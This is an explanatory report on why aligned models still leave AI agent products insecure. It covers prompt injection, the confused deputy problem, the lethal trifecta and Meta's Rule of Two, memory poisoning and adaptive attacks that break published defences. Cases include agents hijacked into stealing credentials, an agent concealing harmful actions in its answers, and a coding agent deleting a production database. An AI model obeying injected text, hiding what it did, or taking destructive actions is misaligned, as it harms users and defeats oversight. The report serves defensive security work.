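# Security risks that remain in AI agent products after the model has been aligned

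## Why a well-behaved model does not make an agent product secure

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software that carries out some of its output, for example by searching a mailbox or editing a file. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text should come next. A chatbot shows its output to a person, who decides what to do about it. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent with access to a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse.

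People buy or install an agent product, which is a language model together with the software, data, credentials, tools and safeguards through which it acts for a user. Credentials are the passwords and access tokens that prove to a mail service that a request comes from the account's owner. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both offer such products and put great effort into training their models to behave well. This training works up to a point, but a product can still let a stranger access the user's mail even when its model behaves as the developer intends.

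### One request, from the user to the mailbox and back

Suppose someone types "summarise my inbox". The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that feeds it content, runs its tool calls and applies permission rules. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word in much the same sense, for the scaffold through which a model receives context, proposes actions and produces effects outside itself. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools with their descriptions into one long text, then runs the model on it. The tools might include one for listing messages, one for opening them and one for sending them.

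The model cannot access the mailbox directly. It can only produce text, so when the task needs something from outside, it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the host software, or harness, executes the call and returns the result as an observation that can influence the model's later steps. For the inbox, the harness fetches the list of unread messages with the user's credentials, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model then requests each message with a separate tool call, and produces a summary once it has read them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this cycle as a loop of planning, acting, observing and adjusting that runs until the agent finishes or needs a human's input.

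By the end, the model's input contains the user's three words, the developer's instructions and whatever forty strangers wrote. The mail service has received a series of requests with valid credentials. It cannot distinguish requests the user wanted from those caused by a model's mistake or by someone who had written to the user.

### What alignment aims at and what security asks

Model-level alignment is training that makes the model itself behave as its developer intends, which includes ignoring malicious instructions. Developers often check it by running the model through many tasks and counting the lapses. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the model before it. This is useful information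 about how the model behaves across a range of ordinary work.

A product's security depends on whether an opponent who chooses its inputs can cause harm. If one email in a million would make the model misbehave, and emails arrived at random, almost nobody would need to worry. But an attacker can look for that one email and send it to everybody. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward internal messages. If the attack works, the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim.

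Developers also cannot make an agent secure by training the model to avoid a list of bad actions, because whether an action is bad depends on its context. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent deleting a file. The command can be identical in a routine clean-up and in an act of sabotage. The difference is whose instruction led to it and whether it serves the task the user set. The same is true of forwarding an email, which is usually routine office work.

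People who assess security therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do. The attackers that Siu and colleagues describe want to extract private data or make the agent act outside its authority. They may know which tools the agent has, and they can plant text in the web pages, emails and documents it processes, but they cannot retrain the model or alter the product's code. For the inbox assistant, the attacker in a sensible threat model might be a stranger who can only send the user an email.

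The attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can reach the product. Six cyber security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that this surface grows with every tool, data source and memory store. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. An agent that summarises mail, for example, needs permission to read it but not to send it. The agencies' examples of excessive access are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

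Defence in depth means using overlapping safeguards, so that if one fails, another may still stop the attack. Anthropic, for example, runs a detector on content entering the model and, in some configurations, a separate filter on outgoing tool calls. Residual risk is the risk that remains with all of a product's safeguards in place.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two rates can differ widely. If a tester makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and succeeds once in each, the success rate is 0.5% by attempt and 100% by scenario.

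### Where the gap comes from

An agent that summarises an inbox has to read what strangers have sent, and current models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they are working on. An attack that places instructions in text the model processes is called a prompt injection, and it is indirect when the text comes from a third party. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's browser agent, lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts and any web page among the possible carriers. In OpenAI's own testing, an automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

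An agent product would break if its model disregarded every instruction it found in a document, because people ask agents to work through a colleague's checklist or follow the set-up notes in a folder. Siu and colleagues object to defences that treat all such text as an attack because they block legitimate work along with attacks.

The agent also acts with the user's authority. A browser agent can take many of the actions its user can, so a successful attack could send money or delete files, whereas the same attack on a plain chatbot would produce misleading text. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user.

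An attacker can do damage through a model that faithfully follows its user by tricking the user into passing on malicious instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee what looked like a routine request to run a prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Alongside ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included one that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences rely on the user's intent, and the instruction came from the legitimate user. A warier model arguably should have refused, and perhaps a later one will, but Anthropic's engineers remark that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. They concluded that only limits on which files the agent could reach and where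 it could send data would have stopped the theft.

An agent product contains parts other than the tested model, such as filters that inspect requests and connectors, the add-ons that link the agent to outside services. A connector that runs on someone else's server can change its behaviour after the user has approved it. The product may also include a second model. When certain safety filters are triggered in Claude Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead, and most of the attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's coding and browser tests were against this older model.

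Agent products can also have ordinary software faults. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let an attacker's code run before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, the program loaded a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could contain commands. The fix was to load the settings after asking. Improving the model's character would not have fixed this fault, because it was in the order of the program's steps.

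### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for part of this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in that directory.

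Hardy insists that the debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. The compiler then ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and the company, and had no way to keep them apart. He rejects the idea of having the compiler check for dangerous file names, because the directory held other sensitive files and more would be added. His remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users would give the compiler a token for their own output file, but they would have no token for the billing file.

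An inbox assistant is in roughly the same position as the Tymshare compiler. It holds real authority, a party with less authority supplies some of its input, and the service it calls checks its credentials and complies. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." One of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios is even closer to the Tymshare case. An update agent has broad write access so that it can install patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. In another scenario, a compromised tool lets an attacker approve payments through a procurement agent. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

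The remedy for a confused deputy works less well for agents. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes the usual case, where it is unclear whom the deputy is serving, from the agent case, where it is unclear what the user intended. Every step of Hardy's compiler had a fixed purpose. One piece of code wrote statistics for the company, another wrote debugging output for the user, and the system only lacked a way to mark which was which. An agent's next step depends on the text it has been given, including the attacker's. Requiring a token to send mail stops an agent that was never supposed to send any, but it helps much less when the user wants replies sent, because the token does not specify which replies.

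*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable". David C argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model. David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an inbox assistant from sending anything on the user's authority while it reads strangers' mail. The assistant would be safer, but much less useful than most people want.

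### How far alignment training helps

Alignment is still important. OpenAI calls model alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and reports that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor. There is a decent case for putting training first, because the model processes the whole task. It may detect that forwarding a tax return has nothing to do with summarising mail, while a filter that sees only the outgoing request might not. A robust model also helps in products whose builders took little care over the harness. Some alignment training is itself a security measure. For example, OpenAI trains its browser agent on the attacks its automated attacker discovers, so that the agent learns to ignore them and keep to the user's intent.

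The gains from model-level defences are large. On a prompt injection benchmark from the testing firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to how the target reacts, succeeded within 100 attempts 5–6% of the time. Anthropic calls these defences strong but says model-level protection "can't stand alone".

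OpenAI's position is closer to this than the word "primary" might suggest. Its remark is about misaligned behaviour from the model, and the company also monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, which is an attack by outsiders, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

Another problem, which better training may even make worse, is that the potential damage from a failure is growing. Risk depends on both how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do, so if the likelihood falls tenfold while the damage rises tenfold, the expected loss stays the same. Anthropic observes that safeguards and training have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as models gain abilities and access. Its engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take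 down an internal service, a level of access that is now routine.

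## Mapping what an agent can read, reach and change

The damage a hijacked agent can do depends mostly on what its owner has connected to it. An assessment therefore starts by listing what the agent reads, which data and credentials it holds, what it can do, what it remembers and which other agents it interacts with. This takes more patience than technical skill, since most of the information is in the product's settings and on the permission pages of the connected services.

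OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines terms for comparing deployments. An agent's reachable surface is everything it could read, change or send data to. Its effective blast radius is the damage that an attack or mistake could still cause despite the controls. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential result it can produce before an independent person or system has to make a decision.

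### What goes into the inventory

For each source of content, the reviewer records who can add text to it. Anyone who knows the address can write to a mailbox, and anyone who can send an invitation may be able to write to a calendar. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's inputs by how far the agent can trust them. It classes the developer's and user's instructions as trusted and tool output as untrusted. It classes collections of reference documents that an agent searches as partially trusted, although most of the research it reviews treats them as safe.

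Credentials often permit more than the agent's tools use. A token that an assistant uses only to read mail may also allow it to delete mail, so the inventory should record every action the service would accept with that token. Credentials can also leak from one agent to another. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a coding assistant with a powerful token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent that was supposed to have fewer rights. An attacker who can send requests only to the second agent can then delete a private project.

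The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend rating actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Sending an email is harder to reverse than drafting one, for example, because a sent email cannot be reliably recalled. Reading data changes nothing in the system, but it belongs in this part of the inventory too because, as OpenAI points out, a disclosure cannot always be undone. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent sends, but the agent has still read the sensitive records and may have another way to pass them on.

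The inventory should also describe what an action means for the business. Suppose an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but it has entered into a contract that nobody asked for. "Can commit the company to contracts" is therefore a more useful description of this ability than "can make payments", though both are accurate.

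If a product keeps notes between sessions, the reviewer needs to know what content can influence those notes and whether the user can see and delete them.

The map also needs to cover other agents that send the agent messages or act on its output. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer support agent uses a scheduling component from an outside supplier. An attacker compromises the component, gets into the support agent's account functions and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An inventory limited to the support agent's own tools would not show that an attacker could reach refunds this way.

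### Two rules for dangerous combinations

A long list of abilities does not show which of them are dangerous together. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, has a short test for one kind of danger, the theft of data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining these three things in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
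- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal data

If an agent can read untrusted content, access private data and send information out, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content, and the agent may then fetch the data and send it out. This theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these abilities. A single connector can supply all three. GitHub's official connector could read private projects and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes containing what it had read.

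The ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison notes that stolen data can leave through any tool that makes a web request, even one that only loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks. Willison says vendors promptly fixed almost all of the many reported cases, usually by blocking the route the data took out. They cannot do that for users who combine tools from several sources, because no single vendor controls the combination.

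Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can "process untrustworthy inputs"
- B: it has "access to sensitive systems or private data"
- C: it is able to "change state or communicate externally"

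Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. A new session starts with a fresh context window, which no longer contains the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, under Meta's rule the agent should not work autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

The Rule of Two covers more than the trifecta because B includes systems as well as data, and C includes changes as well as messages. For example, an agent might read strangers' emails and control the heating in a warehouse, but hold no private data and be unable to send anything. It lacks two parts of the trifecta but has all three of Meta's properties, and a stranger could use it to freeze the stock.

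Not everyone uses "lethal trifecta" in Willison's sense. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, widens the third part to include acting on external services, which brings the definition close to Meta's rule. If a vendor claims its product avoids the lethal trifecta, a reviewer should ask which definition the vendor is using.

### An invented example: the small firm's assistant

An invented furniture maker with twelve employees uses an assistant that reads the office mailbox, the calendar and a shared folder of files. The assistant sends mail from the office address and pays invoices of up to €2,000 each from the firm's bank account without asking anyone. It keeps notes from one session to the next, such as suppliers' usual terms. It has no connection to other agents.

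| Ability | Who can write there | What an attacker could do, and whether the firm could undo it | Part of the trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Anyone with the address | Plant instructions; obtain customers' details. A leak is permanent. | Untrusted content, private data | A, B |
| Read the calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | Plant instructions; learn who is where. A leak is permanent. | Untrusted content, private data | A, B |
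| Read shared files | Staff, an outside bookkeeper, and anyone whose attachments staff have saved | Plant instructions; obtain contracts and payroll. A leak is permanent. | Untrusted content, private data | A, B |
| Keep notes | The assistant, drawing on anything it has read | Influence later sessions. The firm can delete a false note if someone notices it. | Untrusted content, private data | A, B |
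| Send mail | – | Send files out; write to customers in the firm's name. The firm cannot undo this. | Way out | C |
| Pay invoices | – | Collect up to €2,000 at a time. The firm may not get the money back. | Narrow way out (the payment reference) | B, C |

The mailbox alone supplies two parts of the trifecta, so almost any way of sending data out completes it. One email from a stranger could lead the assistant to send the payroll file to an outside address. Another could get it to pay a false invoice without any data leaving the firm. The €2,000 limit applies to each payment, so without a daily limit, repeated payments could empty the account.

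The next table shows what happens when the firm takes something away.

| What the firm removes | Theft of data | Rule of Two | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Possible | A, B, C | Steal files, write in the firm's name, collect payments |
| Sending mail | A few words at a time, through payment references | A, B, C | Collect payments |
| Paying invoices | Possible | A, B, C | Steal files, write in the firm's name |
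| Both sending and paying | Blocked, if there is no other way out | A, B | Mislead staff who rely on its summaries and drafts |
| All content that outsiders can write | Blocked, unless an attack comes through a colleague | B, C | Use a colleague's hijacked account |
| Access to old mail, calendar, files, notes and the bank, so that it only answers single enquiries | Limited to the enquiry itself | A, C | Make promises or send abuse in the firm's name |

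Removing the assistant's ability to send or its ability to pay helps, but it still breaks the Rule of Two because either ability is enough for property C. The firm would have to remove both or put a check in front of both. For its own hypothetical email assistant, Meta suggests allowing messages to trusted recipients, or to anyone once a person has checked the draft.

Meta also lets an agent change its set of properties during a session. The agent might search the web first and open internal systems later, provided it loses the ability to communicate before opening them. The switch must be one-way because the text from the web, including any planted instruction, stays in the model's context.

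### Harm that needs no leak

The most useful criticism of the Rule of Two concerns the last row of the second table. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, and prompt injection can cause worse harm. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as "safe", when such an agent can do harm without access to private data.

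Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system. An agent without B may freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only ones that do not matter to the user's security, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

With that reply, the rule still works, but it is less simple because someone now has to decide which systems count as sensitive. The furniture maker might not think of its outgoing email address as a sensitive system. If a stranger can make the assistant promise refunds from that address, it probably is one, and the last row should be A, B, C.

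Leaks are also a small part of what researchers study. Of the 37 papers on prompt injection that Wang and colleagues collected, 30 studied attacks on integrity, in which the attacker changes what the system does or concludes. Four studied stealing information and two studied disrupting the service. These figures reflect researchers' interests and may not match what criminals do. Even so, a reviewer who looks only for leaks will miss most of the attacks in the literature.

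Some harm comes from work the agent is supposed to do. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that analyse company databases, identifies resource drain as a primary failure mode. Good analysis involves wide searches and repeated checks, which an attacker can use to keep the agent busy at the owner's expense. The study also found a kind of leak that a list of individual permissions would not reveal. An agent can make a series of legitimate queries and combine the results into an answer that discloses what the policy was meant to protect.

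An agent that can only read and report may still cause a loss if someone acts on its report. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a false entry in an assistant's memory affects its check of a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance employee that the payment is safe because it meets company policy, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. The furniture maker faces the same risk if it removes the assistant's bank access but its office manager pays whatever the assistant marks as verified.

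An agent can also do serious damage with no attacker involved. Sotiropoulos describes how a coding agent at the software company Replit invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. An agent with only B and C complies with the Rule of Two and could do the same. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and says it supplements least privilege.

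### Where inventories go wrong

People tend to list only the connectors they remember. Suppose an employee of the furniture maker tried out a tool that saves messages from the website's contact form to the shared folder, and nobody disconnected it when the trial ended. Anyone on the internet can still write to a folder that the firm regards as internal.

Software that is not usually considered part of the agent can also trigger its actions. The firm Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, did not check whether the user had made the click that started one of its built-in tasks (reported in Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Another browser extension could therefore make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Even a correct inventory of Claude's own connectors would have missed this risk, because the other extension was not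 a connector.

An inventory also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a write action or a new destination. It recommends blocking the new ability until its owner has reviewed it, and testing abilities both individually and in combination.

Another mistake is to trust a document because of where it is stored. The furniture maker's shared folder requires a password, but it contains price lists from suppliers, drawings from customers and attachments that staff saved without reading to the end. An instruction in one of these files does not become trustworthy when an employee moves the file into the folder. If the firm disconnects the mailbox to keep strangers' text away from the assistant but leaves the folder connected, property A remains.

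Memory causes a similar problem across sessions. On Monday the assistant might read public enquiries with no access to the bank, and on Tuesday pay invoices with no access to outsiders' mail. Each session passes the Rule of Two when reviewed alone. But if a hostile enquiry influences a note the assistant writes on Monday, the assistant will read that note on Tuesday, when it can make payments. The note should therefore count as untrusted input, even if it looks official, and it stays in memory after the mailbox is disconnected.

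Forkast reports on MemGhost, an attack that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, in which a single email causes an agent to save false content in its memory files without the user noticing. In 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against the open-source personal agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit. These results cover only two set-ups, and other products may do better or worse.

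Companies have tried to influence assistants' memories outside the laboratory too. According to Automation Switch's *How AI agent memory gets poisoned*, Microsoft observed 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days in early 2026. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft called the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The figure counts attempts, so it does not measure how many assistants changed their advice.

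### Checking the map for gaps

OWASP, a foundation best known for its lists of common software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025). The list drew on more than 100 contributors. Once the inventory is finished, a reviewer can check whether it contains enough information to assess each of the ten entries.

The entry on unexpected code execution gives the furniture maker a reason to find out whether the assistant runs small programs to open spreadsheets, an ability missing from the first table. The entry on supply chains is a reason to record who publishes each connector and who can update it. The entry on people's trust in agents is a reason to include the office manager in the map, since a list of the assistant's tools would leave them out. The firm can write "none" for communication between agents, though it should check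 that no supplier has set up an automatic exchange with the assistant.

The entries overlap, so the number of entries that apply is a poor measure of risk. An email that makes the assistant pay a false invoice fits both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Tool Misuse & Exploitation", but the firm loses the same €2,000 whether the reviewer counts it under one entry or both.

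## How prompt injection works and why training has not removed it

Almost every attack on the furniture maker's assistant begins when a stranger's text reaches the model. An ordinary mail program only displays such text, but a language model may act on it because of how it processes input.

### One sequence of tokens

A model works on tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. The harness combines everything it gives the model into a single sequence of tokens. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre stresses that this process does not treat data and instructions separately: "there is only ever 'next token'".

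The harness labels the parts of the sequence with special markers that show where the user's text begins, where a tool's result ends, and so on. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls the labelled parts roles and explains that each should carry a certain amount of authority. Text from a tool, for example, should inform the model but never command it. But the markers are tokens too. They influence the model's output, as the words around them do, and nothing else in the model stops it from acting on an instruction whose label gives it no authority. An operating system, by contrast, blocks a program from opening a file it has no permission to open, however the request is worded.

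A stranger might email the furniture maker to say that a supplier has changed banks and that the assistant should pay the open invoice to a new account. The office manager might type nearly the same sentence. The two messages have different labels, and the model has to give the label more weight than everything else about the sentence. Wang and colleagues describe this as a competition for attention, which is the calculation a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A well-made injection shifts weight from the developer's instructions to the attacker's.

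### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and types something meant to override the developer's instructions. A customer might try to make a shop's chatbot reveal a discount code that the shop told it to keep secret. In an indirect injection, the attacker's instructions are in something the agent reads, such as a stranger's email, and the user is usually the victim. A jailbreak is a related attack in which a user tries to make the model produce content that its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon.

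The term prompt injection dates from 2022, when most language models had no tools and the user was the obvious attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) examined the indirect form. Applications were starting to feed models text retrieved from elsewhere and let them call other software, so an attacker could affect a user remotely. The paper classified the resulting threats and demonstrated several on applications built for the study and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. Most of what worries security reviewers about agents today is a form of indirect prompt injection against models with more valuable tools.

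### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Many engineers approach prompt injection with SQL injection in mind. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a text box on a web page, and the database runs it as a command. David C gives an example of prompt injection that looks much the same. A recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it.

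Engineers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. This works because the engine has separate operations for running a command and storing a value. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token, so engineers can't separate instructions from data in this way. Detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text can all make an attack less likely to work, but David C describes them as attempts to overlay this distinction on a technology that doesn't have it.

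Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a complete fix exists and products only have to apply it. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used SQL and their builders had done little about the risk. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software, and he advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. His argument applies to current models. Someone may eventually design a model with a real boundary between instructions and data, but the agent products on sale now do not have one.

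### Teaching a model whose words count

Model developers have put most of their effort into training. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system's instructions first, followed by the developer's, the user's, and finally any in tool results. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) explains that the model is trained to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. This training makes the model less likely to obey instructions in a stranger's email. It cannot guarantee that the model will ignore them, because the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that applies the ranking, and no independent part checks its work.

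Ye and colleagues looked at what such training teaches. A model could resist an injected command in a web page because it registers that the text came from a tool, or because the command resembles attacks from its training, such as requests for a file of passwords. A test made of familiar attacks could not show which of these was the reason. Only a model that keeps track of the source would be safe against a new attack.

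To measure this, the researchers built small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the classifiers on ordinary web text, putting identical passages under each of five role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening in which the model had written out some reasoning before it answered. The reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning with the correct labels and 83% with all labels removed. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's text, the way the reasoning was written outweighed the label, and it still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as the user's text.

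This kind of confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. An experiment by Ye and colleagues makes it more plausible that the confusion causes attacks to succeed. They wrote attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning, and 61% succeeded. When another model reworded the attacks to remove the characteristic style but keep the argument, 10% succeeded. The experiment targeted only models from 2025, and OpenAI has since trained newer ones against this type of attack.

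### Detectors, and attackers who adapt

A prompt injection probe is a detector that checks incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it. A developer can add one without retraining the model, and it may catch an attack that the model would have followed. But plenty of legitimate text also contains instructions, and the detector can mistake it for an attack. When Google searched the public web for injections, most of its first hits were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Office email also often contains requests such as "please use our new address from Monday". A developer can make the detector more lenient so that it blocks less legitimate text, but it will then miss more attacks.

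Willison argues that a security filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the ones it misses. That's a little harsh, since it would still stop people who copy an old attack from the internet and don't persist. But determined attackers do keep looking, and one large study tested the defences researchers were publishing against attackers of this kind.

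In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attackers to test 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, often using a fixed list of known attacks.

The researchers adapted their attacks in four ways. One method used the mathematics of the model to adjust an attack, and another trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success. A third kept the most promising attacks from each round and had a language model vary them. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 people. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to break it. The table shows the results of the automated attacks on some of the defences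 against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
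| PIGuard | A detector of the same general type | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a harmless request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against a fixed set of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office policy, so a detector that flagged them would also flag legitimate email. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

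Unlike a stranger writing to the furniture maker, these attackers had a lot of computing power and could see the detectors' confidence scores after each attempt. The researchers also warn against using the figures to rank the defences, since they tested them on different benchmarks. The results show that a determined and well-equipped attacker could get past all 12 defences, which is a good reason to distrust a near-zero rate measured with old attacks. They don't show how often a real criminal would go to that trouble.

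### A contest in which the attack had to stay hidden

Users often see only an agent's final answer. If the agent leaks a file and says so, the user can at least limit the damage, for example by changing passwords. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised a public competition around the worse case, in which the agent does the damage and its answer looks normal.

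Gray Swan ran the contest with AI developers and government institutes from the UK and the US. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools such as email or shopping, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operated a computer through screenshots. Each scenario specified the user's innocent request, where the attacker could write and the harmful action the attacker had to cause. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker, who controls the text of a marketing email, has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

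A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer concealed it. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks to succeed, but seven used only the check on the action and two only the check on the answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 8.5% of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, 0.5%. Participants still found a working attack against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

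These rates would be higher without the concealment rule, which excludes harmful actions that the agent's final answer revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer hid the action in roughly half of those. The more robust models took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts, and between a quarter and a half of those stayed hidden. In the remaining cases, the answer revealed the harmful action, which offers a little protection to users who read it carefully.

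Two other findings matter to someone choosing a product. First, a model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had similar scores on a test of hard science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more. Second, attacks that work on a well-defended model often work on others. The researchers took 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and ran them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on the least resistant models rarely worked on the most resistant. An attacker who develops an attack against the best-defended model may therefore be able to use it on many others without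 further work.

The contest was easier for attackers than real conditions would be, because they could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. However, they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several exchanges. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, which may have made them easier to attack, since Kimi K2 resisted attacks somewhat better with reasoning on. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates apply to models that developers have since replaced. The number of successful attacks rose steadily with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off, so the participants were not running out of ideas when the contest ended.

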